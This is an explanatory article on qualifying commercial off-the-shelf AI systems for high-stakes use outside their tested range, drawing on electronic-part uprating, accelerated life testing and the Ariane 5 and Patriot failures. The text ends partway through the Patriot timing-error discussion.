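# Qualifying commercial AI systems for high-stakes use beyond their tested range

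## What it means to use a commercial AI system beyond its tested range

Hospitals, armies, schools and transport authorities buy artificial intelligence as a finished product. Engineers call such a product commercial off-the-shelf (COTS), which means the maker sells it to many customers and the buyer takes it as is, with no control over its design or development. The maker has tested it under certain conditions, but the buyer may want to use it under others, such as with a different group of patients, in a colder climate or in a war. The buyer then has to decide what evidence would justify that use when a mistake could kill someone. Engineers faced the same decision with electronic parts, flight software and nuclear equipment long before they faced it with AI.

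New York City's trial of AI weapons scanners in the subway is a small, well-documented case of using a commercial system beyond its tested range. The portable scanners, sold by the Massachusetts company Evolv, are meant to detect people carrying guns or knives. On an investor call on 15 March 2024, Evolv's chief executive, Peter George, said that subways were not a good use for the product because of "interference with the railways", according to Techdirt's *Gun Detection Tech The Gun Detection Tech Firm Said Wouldn’t Work*. Less than two weeks later, the mayor announced that the city would try the scanners in subway stations. Police ran 2,749 scans at 20 stations over 30 days. The scanners found 12 knives and no guns, and raised 118 false alarms, a rate of 4.29%, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. The city had signed no contract for subway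 use, so it got this evidence before it came to depend on the scanners, whereas many buyers depend on a system before they have such evidence.

### Training data, tested range and intended purpose

"Beyond its range" can mean three things. A use may lie outside the training data, the examples the maker used to build the system. It may lie outside the tested range, the conditions for which there is test evidence of the system's performance. Or it may lie outside the intended purpose, the use the maker says the system is for. People confuse these, but a use can fall outside any one of them and still be within the other two.

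*AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (US National Academies, 2023) gives the example of a model that will be inaccurate in below-freezing weather because it has no training data from such weather. Suppose the maker of a vehicle detector trained it without any winter images, then tested it through a winter in Norway and published the results. A Norwegian buyer using it in winter would be outside the training data but inside the tested range and the intended purpose. The detector may still perform badly, because being inside the tested range means only that somebody has measured its performance. But a buyer who knows that it misses a third of the cars in snow is much better placed than one who knows nothing about how it performs there.

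A system's intended purpose can change even when nothing else does. For example, a hospital might buy software that sorts chest X-rays so that the radiologist reads the worrying ones first. Its patients and X-ray machines match those in the maker's trials. Then, short of staff, the hospital starts sending patients home when the software labels their X-rays "normal", without a radiologist reading them. The images are the same and the measured error rate still applies. But when the software misses an abnormality, the patient now goes home undiagnosed instead of waiting a few more hours for a radiologist's reading.

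Skydio's drones in Ukraine are closer to a pure case of leaving the tested range. The American company had sent about a thousand of them since the full-scale invasion of 2022, according to C4ISRNET's *Dronemaker Skydio hiring team in Ukraine amid strategy shift*. Its main defence contract was with a US Army programme for short-range reconnaissance, which is roughly what Ukraine wanted drones for. Russian jamming was intense, but Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, said the Army programme had not focused on resisting it. He called his own drone "not a very successful platform on the front lines", as quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *US worried its drones failed to turn tide in Ukraine* (2024). Skydio may still have flown against jammers, since Bry's statement covers only the priorities of its main military customer. The purpose was not at fault, because Fornusek, in *WSJ: Small US-made drones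 perform poorly in Ukraine*, lists scouting, search and rescue, and war-crimes investigations among the things American drones did well in the same war.

Buyers of a general-purpose language model usually cannot find the edge of its training data, because the makers of the leading commercial models do not publish the data. A hospital in Wales that wants a model to summarise discharge letters in Welsh, for example, cannot look up how many such letters, if any, the model was trained on. Even full access would be of limited help. The collections run to trillions of words, and models cope with plenty of inputs that match nothing in them, so being "outside" the data is a matter of distance, and there is no agreed way to measure that distance. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) names several mathematical candidates, then suggests that certifiers may have to settle for rough grades,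 from "in-distribution" to "very far OOD". (OOD, or out-of-distribution, describes inputs that differ in kind or frequency from those in the system's training and testing.) Hidden training data also make public tests less reliable, because a high score may reflect memory if the test questions were in the data.

The intended purpose is not much help with these models either, since their makers offer them for almost any use that the terms do not forbid. So the buyer has to work from the tested range, which the buyer can enlarge without the makers' training data. The US Army did this at Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert from 20 to 29 July 2026, when nearly 10,000 troops tested more than 90 technologies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*. Devices overheated in heat of about 43°C, some ran for less time than their makers' descriptions suggested,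 and hills obstructed the radio links to drones, according to Interia's *Wojna przyszłości miała wyglądać inaczej. Test armii USA ujawnił problemy*, which drew on the Wall Street Journal.

The operational design domain (ODD), a term from automated driving, is the stated set of conditions, such as place, weather and speed, in which an automated system is designed to work. The operating profile is how often each kind of condition or input occurs in use. A buyer needs both because a system's average error rate can rise within its ODD when the operating profile changes. For example, a driverless shuttle might have an ODD that includes both dry weather, where it errs on 0.1% of its decisions, and heavy rain, where it errs on 5%. If heavy rain made up 1% of the maker's tests and the rest were dry, the average error rate was about 0.15%. In a city where it rains heavily 30% of the time, the shuttle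 would err on about 1.6% of its decisions, roughly ten times the rate in the maker's tests.

Conditions include the surroundings as well as what reaches the sensor. New York has 472 subway stations, many with several entrances, and a person with a gun could walk to an entrance without a scanner, as Fortune noted in *New Yorkers immediately protest new AI-based weapons detectors on subways* (2024). Testing the scanner alone would not reveal this gap.

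### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use. Statisticians classify these shifts by what has changed. If x is the input, such as a scan of a person, and y is the outcome the system predicts, such as whether that person has a weapon, then P(x) is how often each input occurs, P(y) is how often each outcome occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability of an outcome given a particular input.

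In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of each outcome for a given input, P(y|x), stays the same. For example, Evolv's scanners in schools flagged harmless laptops, binders and water bottles that pupils carried through them, according to a complaint by the FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator.

Label shift occurs when the frequency of outcomes, P(y), changes but each outcome still produces the same sort of input. Guns are very rare among subway riders. Vital City's *Subway Gun Scanners* estimated that scanners across the whole system, which carries almost 4 million people a day, would remove a couple of dozen guns.

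Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and outcome, P(y|x). For example, a pickup truck in an aerial photograph probably belongs to a farmer, but once an army starts moving troops in pickup trucks, the same photograph calls for a different answer.

Label shift is the easiest of these to overlook, because the device itself performs exactly as before. Let s be the share of weapons that a scanner catches, f the share of unarmed people it wrongly flags, and p the share of people who carry a weapon. The chance that an alarm is real is

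sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

Suppose s is 90%, and take f as 4.3%, about the rate in the subway trial. If one person in a thousand is armed, roughly one alarm in 49 is real. If one in a million is armed, about one alarm in 48,000 is real. Guards who search tens of thousands of innocent people for every weapon they find will stop searching carefully. A buyer could not foresee this from the maker's figures for s and f alone, even if both were accurate.

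Adjusting a system's settings does not necessarily correct for a shift. The FTC alleged that after one school's scanner failed to detect a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a pupil, officials raised its sensitivity and the false alarm rate went to 50%. A product that starts within its tested range can also leave it later without being moved. The National Academies mention dirt building up on sensors and slow changes in the landscapes that satellites photograph. Even an update to a sensor's software can alter the data enough to matter.

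### Qualification, screening, certification and validation

Qualification means showing with evidence that a product is fit for a particular use under stated conditions. It applies only to that use, so a scanner might qualify for a stadium gate but not for a station platform. Screening checks individual units, as when a factory tests every chip to discard the bad ones. Electronics buyers do both, and they use a separate term, uprating, for assessing whether a part will work outside the temperature range its maker specifies.

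Screening is less useful for AI because every copy of a given model version is identical. There are no bad copies to reject, although the cameras and sensors around the model still vary. A fault in one copy is also present in all the others. Lohn compares this with human operators, whose differences give some protection against a whole fleet failing in the same way, but whom it would be impractical to test individually in depth. One thorough test of a model covers every copy, provided that the maker does not later replace the model without notice.

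Certification is a formal declaration, usually by a regulator or an accredited body, that a product meets a stated standard. It covers only what the standard covers. If the standard has no test for jamming, a certified drone may still crash when it is jammed.

Different professions use the word "validation" differently. Systems engineers use it for checking that a product does what its users need, and "verification" for checking that it matches its specification. Machine-learning developers hold back some examples to tune a model and call them validation data, so this kind of validation is part of building the model and doesn't show that it is fit for any use. In medical research, "external validation" means testing a model on patients from a hospital that had no part in developing it, which is fairly close to qualification. A buyer who reads "validated" in a brochure should ask what the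 maker did to validate the system.

How much of the evidence must be gathered before use depends on how much harm one failure can do. Lohn observes that regulators allowed driverless cars on the road in limited numbers and confined areas, and monitored their performance. A nuclear reactor can't be tested this way because the effects of a single complete failure could spread far beyond the site, so the nuclear industry estimates the likelihood of failures before operation begins. A commercial AI system could resemble either case, depending on who buys it.

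### What "high-stakes" demands in numbers

The international standard IEC 61508, which covers electrical and programmable safety systems in any industry, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). Each level has a target rate of dangerous failure, measured per use for functions that are rarely used and per hour for those that work often or continuously.

| Level | Dangerous failures per use | Dangerous failures per hour |
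|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The per-use column follows Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*. Pilz's *IEC 62061* shows that the same hourly bands apply for SIL 1 to 3 under the related machinery standard.

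If every error is dangerous, an AI system with a 1% error rate is just within the best end of the table's per-use range for SIL 1. But according to Pepperl+Fuchs, a supplier of industrial sensors, the per-use column is for functions that face at most one demand a year, and people rarely buy AI systems for such infrequent use. At one case an hour, the system's rate of dangerous errors would be a thousand times the hourly limit for SIL 1. To get under that limit, it would have to go 1,000 hours, about six weeks, between cases. Even if only one error in a hundred were dangerous, the rate at one case an hour would still be ten times the limit.

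Real systems work much faster than that. Lohn calculated that a classifier processing ten images a second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to reach even the lowest graded level in aviation, which allows one failure in a thousand hours. SIL 1 is a hundred times stricter. The best image classifiers of 2020 still made more than one error in a hundred. Those scores are old, but a model with a tenth as many errors would still fall far short.

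The comparison is harsh and in one respect unfair, because a SIL applies to a whole safety function, and engineers can build a reliable function from less reliable parts. They can add a second, independent sensor, let a person step in, or restrict the vehicle to dry, sunny places. The most strictly regulated industries have spent a century designing their systems around operators who make mistakes. But these remedies are weakest in the conditions that concern a buyer here. Fog can blind two cameras at once, and a person who steps in needs time and a working radio link.

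The 1% error rate is probably too optimistic. Developers usually measure it on examples drawn at random from the same pool as the training data, so it describes performance only on similar inputs. Lohn also ran experiments on how accuracy falls as images get worse and found that the decline was often gradual, so a buyer may be able to measure it. Demonstrating rates like those in the table by testing alone would take more trials than most buyers could run. The aviation software standard DO-178C also warns against treating software errors like random hardware failures. Safety engineers therefore set their test results inside an assurance case, a structured argument that links claims about a system to the evidence for them.

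## Commercial electronic parts used outside their temperature rating

In the 1990s, aircraft and weapons manufacturers began using computer chips at temperatures outside the range the chipmakers guaranteed. The procedure the manufacturers developed for deciding when this was safe is one of the closest precedents for a buyer who wants to use a commercial AI system beyond its tested range.

A chip's datasheet lists the conditions under which the maker guarantees the part, including its temperature range. The International Electrotechnical Commission's guide *Process management for avionics* (2018) gives the usual ranges: 0 to 70°C for commercial parts, -40 to 85°C for industrial, -40 to 125°C for automotive and -55 to 125°C for military. Electronics in an aircraft or a missile may need the whole military range, but by the late 1990s many of the chips their designers wanted were sold only for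 the commercial range.

### Why wide-temperature parts became scarce

*An Uprateability Risk Assessment Methodology* (Mishra, 2005), a University of Maryland thesis, reports that military-grade parts made up a sizeable share of all electronic parts sold before the 1980s. The markets for computers, telecommunications and consumer goods then outgrew the military market. The chip maker AMD left the military business in 1994 to focus on computing and communications, and Intel took its last orders for military parts in December 1997. The trade magazine Electronics Cooling attributed these departures to business plans rather than a lack of technical skill.

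US policy pushed buyers the same way. The Pentagon had about 31,000 military specifications and standards, which prescribed in minute detail how suppliers should make and test things, according to the Clinton White House's *New Ways of Doing Business*. A programme manager who wanted to use a commercial standard needed a waiver, and could expect blame if anything went wrong. On 29 June 1994, the defence secretary, William Perry, reversed the rule, so that managers needed a waiver to use a military specification instead. He wrote in his memo, the Department of Defense's *Specifications & Standards* (1994), that the department "must increase access to commercial state-of-the-art technology". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Perry Begins Overhaul of Defense Procurement*, he complained that the old rules had left weapons with older technology than new commercial products had.

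The policy removed an obstacle to using commercial parts but did not change the temperatures at which they had to work. In *Flash Test Experience at Extended Temperatures* (2013), Kendziorski counted 22 types of NOR flash memory among roughly 6,000 standard military parts, but still no NAND flash, the kind used in memory cards and phones. An engineer who wanted NAND flash in a missile therefore had to start from a part made for another market. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) notes that defence still buys many kinds of chip and few of each.

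### What a temperature rating guarantees

Most datasheets contain two sets of limits. Within the recommended operating conditions, the maker guarantees the part's electrical characteristics, such as its speed and the current it draws. The absolute maximum ratings are wider, and beyond them the part may suffer physical damage. A buyer might want to run a chip at 100°C when its recommended range ends at 70°C and its absolute maximum is 150°C. Electronics Cooling reported that some makers told researchers a part's performance might drift between these limits but its useful life would not shorten, while Motorola had concerns about reliability during prolonged use.

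Buyers argued that the commercial temperature limit often had little to do with what the chip could withstand. The 0 to 70°C range was in use by the 1950s, before microchips existed, and was probably meant to control leakage in early transistors, according to *Uprating*, guidance from the US Navy's Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA). Makers also leave a margin between the rating and the temperature at which a part stops working, which lets them sell more of what they produce and test less of it. Many makers used the same silicon for every grade. Intel wrote in its 1990 catalogue of military products that there was "no distinction between commercial product and military product in the wafer fabrication process". The military version mainly got more inspection and testing.

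The view that a commercial chip is a military chip that nobody has tested at -55°C is nearly right, but the extra testing also removed the chips that failed it. A buyer of the commercial version may receive some of those chips.

### How uprating works

Uprating is the whole assessment of a part for use outside its rating. Upscreening, a narrower term, means testing parts at the wider temperatures and keeping those that pass. A working group from the avionics industry and CALCE, a research centre at the University of Maryland, wrote a guidebook on the methods. *An Avionics Guide to Uprating of Electronic Parts* (Humphrey, Condra and colleagues, 2000) summarises that guidebook. IEC's guide covers the same subject. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance and is not binding by itself.

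IEC discourages uprating and reserves it for cases with no reasonable alternative. The engineer first looks for another part with a wide enough rating, perhaps one made for cars, and then considers changing the conditions, for example by adding a fan or agreeing on a milder temperature requirement with the customer. CALCE suggests warming a cold part before the equipment needs it. The engineer records the result of this search. If uprating is still necessary, IEC prefers the version of the part on sale with the widest temperature rating, to minimize how far the part operates outside its rating. The absolute maximum ratings still apply.

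The next step is to identify the risks, which Wright, Humphrey and McCluskey (1997) divided into three in *Uprating Electronic Components for Use Outside Their Temperature Specification Limits*. The die, the piece of silicon itself, may degrade, for instance through electromigration, in which the current gradually displaces the metal in the chip's tiny wires. The package around the die may crack or let in moisture. Or the part may survive but perform its electrical function badly. Each risk needs its own evidence, because a chip that works correctly when first used at high temperature can still wear out within a year.

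Engineers then choose among three methods, which deal mainly with electrical performance. In the simplest, parameter conformance, the engineer picks the datasheet limits that matter for the circuit, leaves them unchanged, and measures parts over the wider temperature range, plus a margin. A part that stays within those limits passes.

In parameter re-characterization, the engineer measures a sample of parts over the wider temperature range to see how far each characteristic drifts and how much the parts differ. The engineer then writes new limits where necessary and checks that the circuit will work with them. Mishra used this method on a Texas Instruments amplifier rated from -40 to 85°C, testing 50 of them at -65, 25 and 125°C. At 125°C, 49 stayed within every limit in the datasheet. The other had an input current of 22.9 nanoamps, above the limit of 20. Mishra still judged the amplifier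 fit for use up to 125°C, because a graph elsewhere in the datasheet showed 30 nanoamps at that temperature and a wide-range version of the part had a limit of 50.

That is reasonable if the circuit can tolerate 30 nanoamps, but the graph cannot show whether it can. The sample was also small. With one failure in 50 amplifiers, the true share over the limit could be as high as 9%, at 95% confidence.

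Stress balancing lets the part run in hotter surroundings by making it produce less heat. The temperature that matters most is that of the junction, the active region inside the chip, which is approximately

junction temperature = surrounding temperature + (thermal resistance × power).

Suppose a chip with a thermal resistance of 50°C per watt uses 1 watt, and its maker rates it for surroundings of up to 70°C. At that limit, its junction reaches 120°C. If an engineer runs the chip more slowly so that it uses half a watt, the surroundings can reach 95°C, 25 degrees above the rating, before the junction reaches 120°C.

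IEC's fourth option is to test the whole circuit board or the finished equipment at the wider temperatures. IEC recommends functional tests at this level whichever option is used, because a part can meet all its limits while the circuit around it fails.

Even if a design can work at 125°C, some units may fail at that temperature. IEC therefore separates the assessment of the design from quality assurance for the individual parts, and warns that a few outliers can invalidate the results from a sample. It also describes a Motorola power controller in which one voltage threshold peaked at an intermediate temperature, so measuring only at the two extremes would have missed the worst value. Where possible, the parts should come from a single production lot. The equipment maker documents the uprating, tells the customer about it, monitors the chip maker's design changes, and collects data on failures.

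All of this work falls to the company that builds the equipment. According to IEC, using a part outside its limits normally voids the chip maker's warranty. The Navy's guidance, in a parts-selection document called SD-18, makes the equipment manufacturer, not the government or the chip maker, responsible for meeting every safety, mission and performance requirement. SD-18 lets an engineer go outside a part's surrounding temperature range after an assessment, because it does not count that range as a maximum rating, but it treats the limits on voltage, current and junction temperature as fixed.

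### The makers' objections and the evidence

Other parts of the Navy wanted uprating banned. According to Wilson (1999), in *Industry, government weigh in on COTS upscreening issue*, the Defense Standardization Program Office commissioned a study in the late 1990s that drew on interviews with more than 50 companies, agencies and individuals. The Naval Surface Warfare Center's recommendation was to "never allow" uprating, and chip makers and nearly all the military commands that used the equipment also opposed it. The study found that the practice was common anyway, in commercial and military aircraft and in weapons. The Boeing 777's avionics, for instance, contain many uprated parts.

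The makers worried first about liability. When a supplier built a part to a government specification, the government accepted much of the risk, but a maker had no such protection when its commercial part was used in a missile. Texas Instruments stated that military use of its plastic-packaged chips was "fully at the risk of the Buyer". Richard Biddle, a reliability manager at Texas Instruments, wrote in COTS Journal that some makers refused to sell commercial parts directly to military contractors, or to give them information that might help them exceed the datasheet's limits.

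Biddle's technical objection is harder to answer. Whether a chip can stand extra heat depends on design details the buyer cannot see. His worked example is electromigration, where wear depends on both temperature and current density, or how much current each wire carries for its thickness. The table shows the number of years until 0.5% of the chips fail in his model.

| Junction temperature | Heavily loaded wires (500,000 A/cm²) | Lightly loaded wires (200,000 A/cm²) |
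|---|---|---|
| 85°C | 47.0 years | 293.5 years |
| 105°C | 10.0 years | 62.7 years |
| 125°C | 2.5 years | 15.6 years |
| 135°C | 1.3 years | 8.2 years |

A chip whose wires carry a low current density lasts over eight years at 135°C, while one whose wires carry a high current density lasts little more than one. Both would pass an electrical test at 135°C on the day of purchase. Older, simpler chips tended to have low current densities, but designers of fast modern chips make everything as small as they can, which uses up the margin. Makers treat current densities as trade secrets, so the buyer cannot tell which kind of chip is inside the package.

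The plastic around the chip raises a similar problem. Some plastics contain a flame retardant that releases bromine when hot, which weakens the joints between the chip and its gold connecting wires. Texas Instruments compared several plastics and found that the joints had a life of 9.5 years at 105°C but only about four months at 150°C with one of them, and more than five years at 150°C with two others. A buyer would rarely know which plastic a chip had.

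Biddle's employer had an interest in selling purpose-made parts, and his electromigration figures come from a model, not from chips in service. But his point about hidden margin is still valid. The buyers reply that commercial and military chips share the same silicon, which doesn't answer his point because they can't tell from a shared design how much spare life it has.

The makers' own case weakened a little when some began selling "enhanced plastic" parts in 2002. Mishra looked at 356 of these from Texas Instruments and found that 180 had a wider temperature rating than the ordinary commercial version, with the same electrical limits. He found no verifiable difference in how the company had qualified the packages. The prices were generally two to five times higher. This looked to Mishra like some form of uprating by the makers themselves. But a maker has design data that outsiders lack,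 and a customer who buys the wider rating also gets a guarantee. Texas Instruments still offers such parts for aerospace and defence, according to its *What are ratings?*.

Published test results partly support both sides. Kendziorski, whose company sells upscreening, reported on more than 5,000 lots of memory chips since 1999. On average, between 0.8% and 6.2% of the chips failed, depending on the type of memory, in tests that typically ran from -55 to 125°C. The great majority therefore had the margin that buyers counted on, but a system with 100 unscreened chips of even the best type would probably contain a bad one. Screening also does harm. Jack Stradley of the chip supplier Rochester Electronics, who also had a commercial interest, told Wilson that static electricity and other electrical damage during handling typically ruined 0.5% of parts and left an unknown number of "walking wounded"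 that would fail later.

A screen can also fail to put a part in the condition it is meant to test. One of Kendziorski's customers returned a memory module in which a single bit kept its value at -20°C but lost it at -30°C. A tiny defect in an insulating layer caused the failure. To explain why screening had missed it, Kendziorski pointed to thermal soak, the time a part takes to reach the temperature of the air around it. Presumably the test ran after the tester had reached the right temperature but before the chip had.

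Mishra also tried to predict which parts would succeed. Using only datasheets and other documents, he sorted the 153 parts in an avionics control system that had to work from -55 to 115°C. Of these, 57 needed no uprating, 40 had a high chance of success, 10 had a low chance and 27 were unsuitable. He could not classify the other 19. Missing information was a constant difficulty. For 59 parts, he could not find the thermal resistance, which is needed to calculate the junction temperature.

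In a separate case study, he judged that a capacitor rated to 85°C at full voltage had a low chance of success, then tested it. At 125°C, the average capacitance of ten samples was just over the maker's limit, and their energy losses reached 1.4%, above the permitted 1%. The amplifier came from the high-chance group, so both predictions held, but two parts are too few to validate the method.

All these figures count failures on the test bench. They do not measure how many uprated parts later failed in aircraft, which is what the makers and buyers were arguing about.

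### Accelerated life testing

A chip may have to work for ten years, and no buyer can wait that long for a test result. Chip makers get round this by running the parts hot. Many of the processes that wear out a chip speed up with temperature in a way that the Arrhenius equation describes, so a short time at high temperature can stand for a long time at a lower one. The ratio between the two is the acceleration factor:

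A = exp[(E / k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

Here T_use and T_test are the temperatures in use and under test, in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273.15), and k is Boltzmann's constant, 0.00008617 electronvolts per kelvin. E is the activation energy, which measures how strongly the wear depends on temperature. Analog Devices' *Details of Reliability Calculations* uses an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, a test temperature of 125°C and a use temperature of 55°C.

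The temperatures are 398.15 and 328.15 kelvins, and the difference between their reciprocals is 0.000536. Dividing 0.7 by k gives 8,123. Multiplying these two results gives about 4.35, and the exponential of 4.35 is about 78 (Analog Devices gives 77). A test of 1,000 hours, or six weeks, therefore represents about 78,000 hours of use, or nearly nine years.

The equation lets a maker demonstrate a much lower failure rate with the same number of chips and test hours. Suppose a maker tests 100 chips at high temperature for 1,000 hours and none fails. By the formula that Analog Devices uses, the maker can be 90% confident that the failure rate at 55°C is below 3 in 10 million per hour, which lies within the hourly band for SIL 2, the second of the four safety grades in IEC 61508. If the maker had run the same test at 55°C, it could only have claimed a rate below 2.3 in 100,000 per hour, which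 is too high even for SIL 1.

The factor also depends heavily on the activation energy. At 0.5 electronvolts, the factor would be 22, and the six-week test would be equivalent to about two and a half years of use. At 1.0 electronvolts, the factor would be 500, and the test would be equivalent to 57 years. A maker has to measure the activation energy for each kind of wear, and a complex chip has several kinds at once. Biddle therefore thought buyers could not use the equation accurately on a complex chip without knowing its design.

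The method also assumes, as NASA explains, that the higher stress produces the same failure mechanisms as normal use, only sooner. If a chip fails at 200°C because its plastic softens, the result doesn't indicate how long it would last at 55°C. Heat also doesn't speed up every failure mechanism, so makers run separate tests for failures caused by moisture and by repeated heating and cooling.

### How much of this carries over to AI

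Much of the procedure would work for an AI system with little change. Suppose a hospital wants to use a commercial X-ray reader on portable machines, but the maker has tested it only on fixed ones. Following IEC's order, the hospital would first look for a product tested on portable machines, or ask whether it could send these patients to a fixed machine. If neither were possible, it would collect X-rays from its own portable machines and measure the software's error rate on them. It could hold the software to the maker's published figure, as in parameter conformance, or accept a worse figure and arrange the radiologists' work around it, as in re-characterization. It could also give the software an easier job, as in stress balancing, for example by letting it read only the clearest images and sending the rest to a radiologist.

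Testing with a margin also applies to AI systems. An engineer who needs a part to work at 115°C tests it somewhat hotter, and a hospital could likewise include images a little worse than any it expects. It should also test the images in between, because a model's errors may not rise steadily as images get worse. The Motorola controller, for example, had its worst value in the middle of its range. The hospital would also need to confirm that its test images really have the fault it thinks they have, since Kendziorski's memory module passed a cold test in which it may never have got cold.

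SD-18's rule is useful because it makes one party responsible before anything goes wrong. AI makers often restrict certain uses in their terms, much as Texas Instruments did, and a buyer who changes an AI system's purpose may also take on legal duties. But a disclaimer only identifies who isn't responsible, so someone on the buyer's side still has to sign for the evidence.

Timnit Gebru and colleagues borrowed the idea of a datasheet from the electronics industry in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), which proposed that anyone who releases a dataset should document how they collected it, what it contains and what it is suitable for. A chip's datasheet states limits that the maker guarantees under given conditions, but the documents that come with an AI model mostly report test scores, which don't guarantee how the model will perform in a hospital where it hasn't been tested.

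The chip industry is also well ahead in telling customers about changes. When Texas Instruments moved production of one power-supply part to another factory, the part drew more current, so the company raised the datasheet limit from 30 to 36 milliamps and issued a notice. Texas Instruments (2020) gave customers 90 days' warning before shipping some parts with copper connecting wires instead of gold, and Texas Instruments (2026) announced another change of the same kind. Buyers who uprate parts need these warnings most, because the maker checks a new version only within the official rating. A change that makes no difference at 70°C might matter at 115°C, and the buyer's old test results would no longer apply.

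An AI maker that replaces the model behind an online service without telling anyone is, in effect, shipping a redesigned chip under the old part number. The new model may score higher on the maker's tests and still do worse on X-rays from portable machines, which the maker never tried. Such a swap can be hard to spot. Kendziorski described a batch of memory chips that all worked and whose markings passed inspection, but the silicon inside came from a different manufacturer. The only electrical sign was that the chips took longer to store data than the datasheet allowed. A buyer can open a chip to check it, but a hospital that sends images to a model over the internet sees only the answers. The hospital would need a contract that requires notice of model changes, a fixed version where the maker offers one, and its own set of test images to rerun at intervals.

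Accelerated testing does not carry over to AI models. Heat and current wear a chip out over years, so testers can speed up the wear. A model does not wear out, and it will handle a given image the same way on its thousandth day as on its first. Its errors depend on which images it receives, and no known law lets testers calculate its failure rate on ordinary images from its results on hard ones. For example, a model might read 10,000 blurred X-rays correctly and still miss a rare disease in a sharp one.

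The nearest equivalent for AI is to test mainly on rare, difficult cases and then weight the results by how often each kind occurs in use. This can greatly reduce the amount of testing, but the weights come from the operating profile, which a buyer moving into new conditions may not know. It also covers only the difficulties that testers thought to include. In the chip example, the Arrhenius equation let the maker claim a failure rate 78 times lower. Without such a law, an AI buyer has to run about 78 times as many trials to claim a rate that low.

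## Ariane 5 and the Patriot missile, two proven systems used in new conditions

Software does not wear out as a chip does, so engineers tend to trust a program that has worked for years. The European rocket Ariane 5 and the American Patriot air-defence missile both failed in the 1990s because they ran old software in new conditions. Neither was a commercial product, but investigators traced each failure to a particular calculation, so engineers can see exactly what went wrong when each system left its tested range.

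### Ariane 5's first flight

Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. About 30 seconds after lift-off, it swerved and then broke up. The failure cost about 1.9 billion francs ($370 million) and delayed the programme by a year, according to *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996).

Ariane 5 steered using an inertial reference system, in which gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer tracked where the rocket was pointing and how it was moving. The system was practically the same as Ariane 4's, including the software. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the software failed while converting a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. The number was too large because Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4.

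The computer then shut itself down, as its specification required after any such error. The identical backup unit had failed for the same reason less than a tenth of a second earlier. The active unit's last output was diagnostic data, which the rocket's main computer treated as flight data. The main computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not happened, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

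Programmers can protect a conversion with extra instructions for handling a number that is too large. The engineers had found seven variables whose conversion might fail in this way. They protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below 80% of its capacity. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of the horizontal-velocity number on Ariane 4's trajectory. But the Board found no evidence that anyone had checked the reasoning against trajectory data, and the source code contained no justification for leaving the three unprotected.

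The calculation that failed belonged to a function that aligns the inertial system while the rocket stands on the pad, and it served no purpose after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets, engineers had let the function run for about 40 seconds into the flight so that, if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the launch team could restart it without a new alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. The team used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need it, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. The Board presumed that they thought it unwise to change software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

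The system had passed rigorous tests, some of them harsher than anything expected on Ariane 5, but nobody had tested it with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. The supplier could have done this on the ground by feeding in simulated accelerometer signals while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation. The Board concluded that such a test would have exposed the fault. The main reason the supplier did not run it was that the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's requirements.

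The project's ground simulations of the whole flight gave it a second chance to find the fault. The project originally planned to include the real inertial units, but decided in 1992 to simulate them in software, partly because the units already counted as fully qualified and partly for practical reasons, such as the difficulty of producing precise enough test signals. The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid, but thought it risky to assume that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the units. After the accident, investigators ran the software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

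Le Lann, a researcher at the French computing institute INRIA, disputed the Board's verdict of "specification and design errors in the software". He argued that the programmers were wrongly blamed for a mistake made earlier, when the project failed to turn the rocket's real conditions into requirements. The Board's own findings largely support him, since the customer left the new trajectory out of the requirements and the supplier could hardly have tested for it. The Board also wanted every mission-critical device to come with a statement of its operating limits, like a chip's datasheet. If the inertial system had come with one, an engineer could have compared its velocity limit with the new trajectory.

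### The Patriot at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers and injured 98, according to *Deadly Round-Off Error* (Saǧlam, 2016). The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base did not fire. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, investigated the failure in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

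Raytheon designed the Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour. To avoid detection, a battery was meant to operate for only a few hours in one place before moving. In the Gulf, the batteries mostly stayed in fixed positions and faced Scuds, which fly at about 3,750 miles per hour. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

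When the Patriot's radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the missile will be next and examines only that part of the sky, called the range gate. If the object appears there, the computer confirms it as a Scud and keeps tracking it. The prediction depends on the missile's velocity and on the time, which the computer counted in tenths of a second. To convert the count to seconds, it multiplied by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has endless digits, just as one third does in decimal, and the computer had room for only 24 bits. The stored value was too small by one part in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. After 100 hours, which is 360,000 seconds, the calculated time was therefore wrong by

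360,000 / 1,048,576 = 0.3433 seconds.

GAO calculated how far the range gate would move as the error grew.

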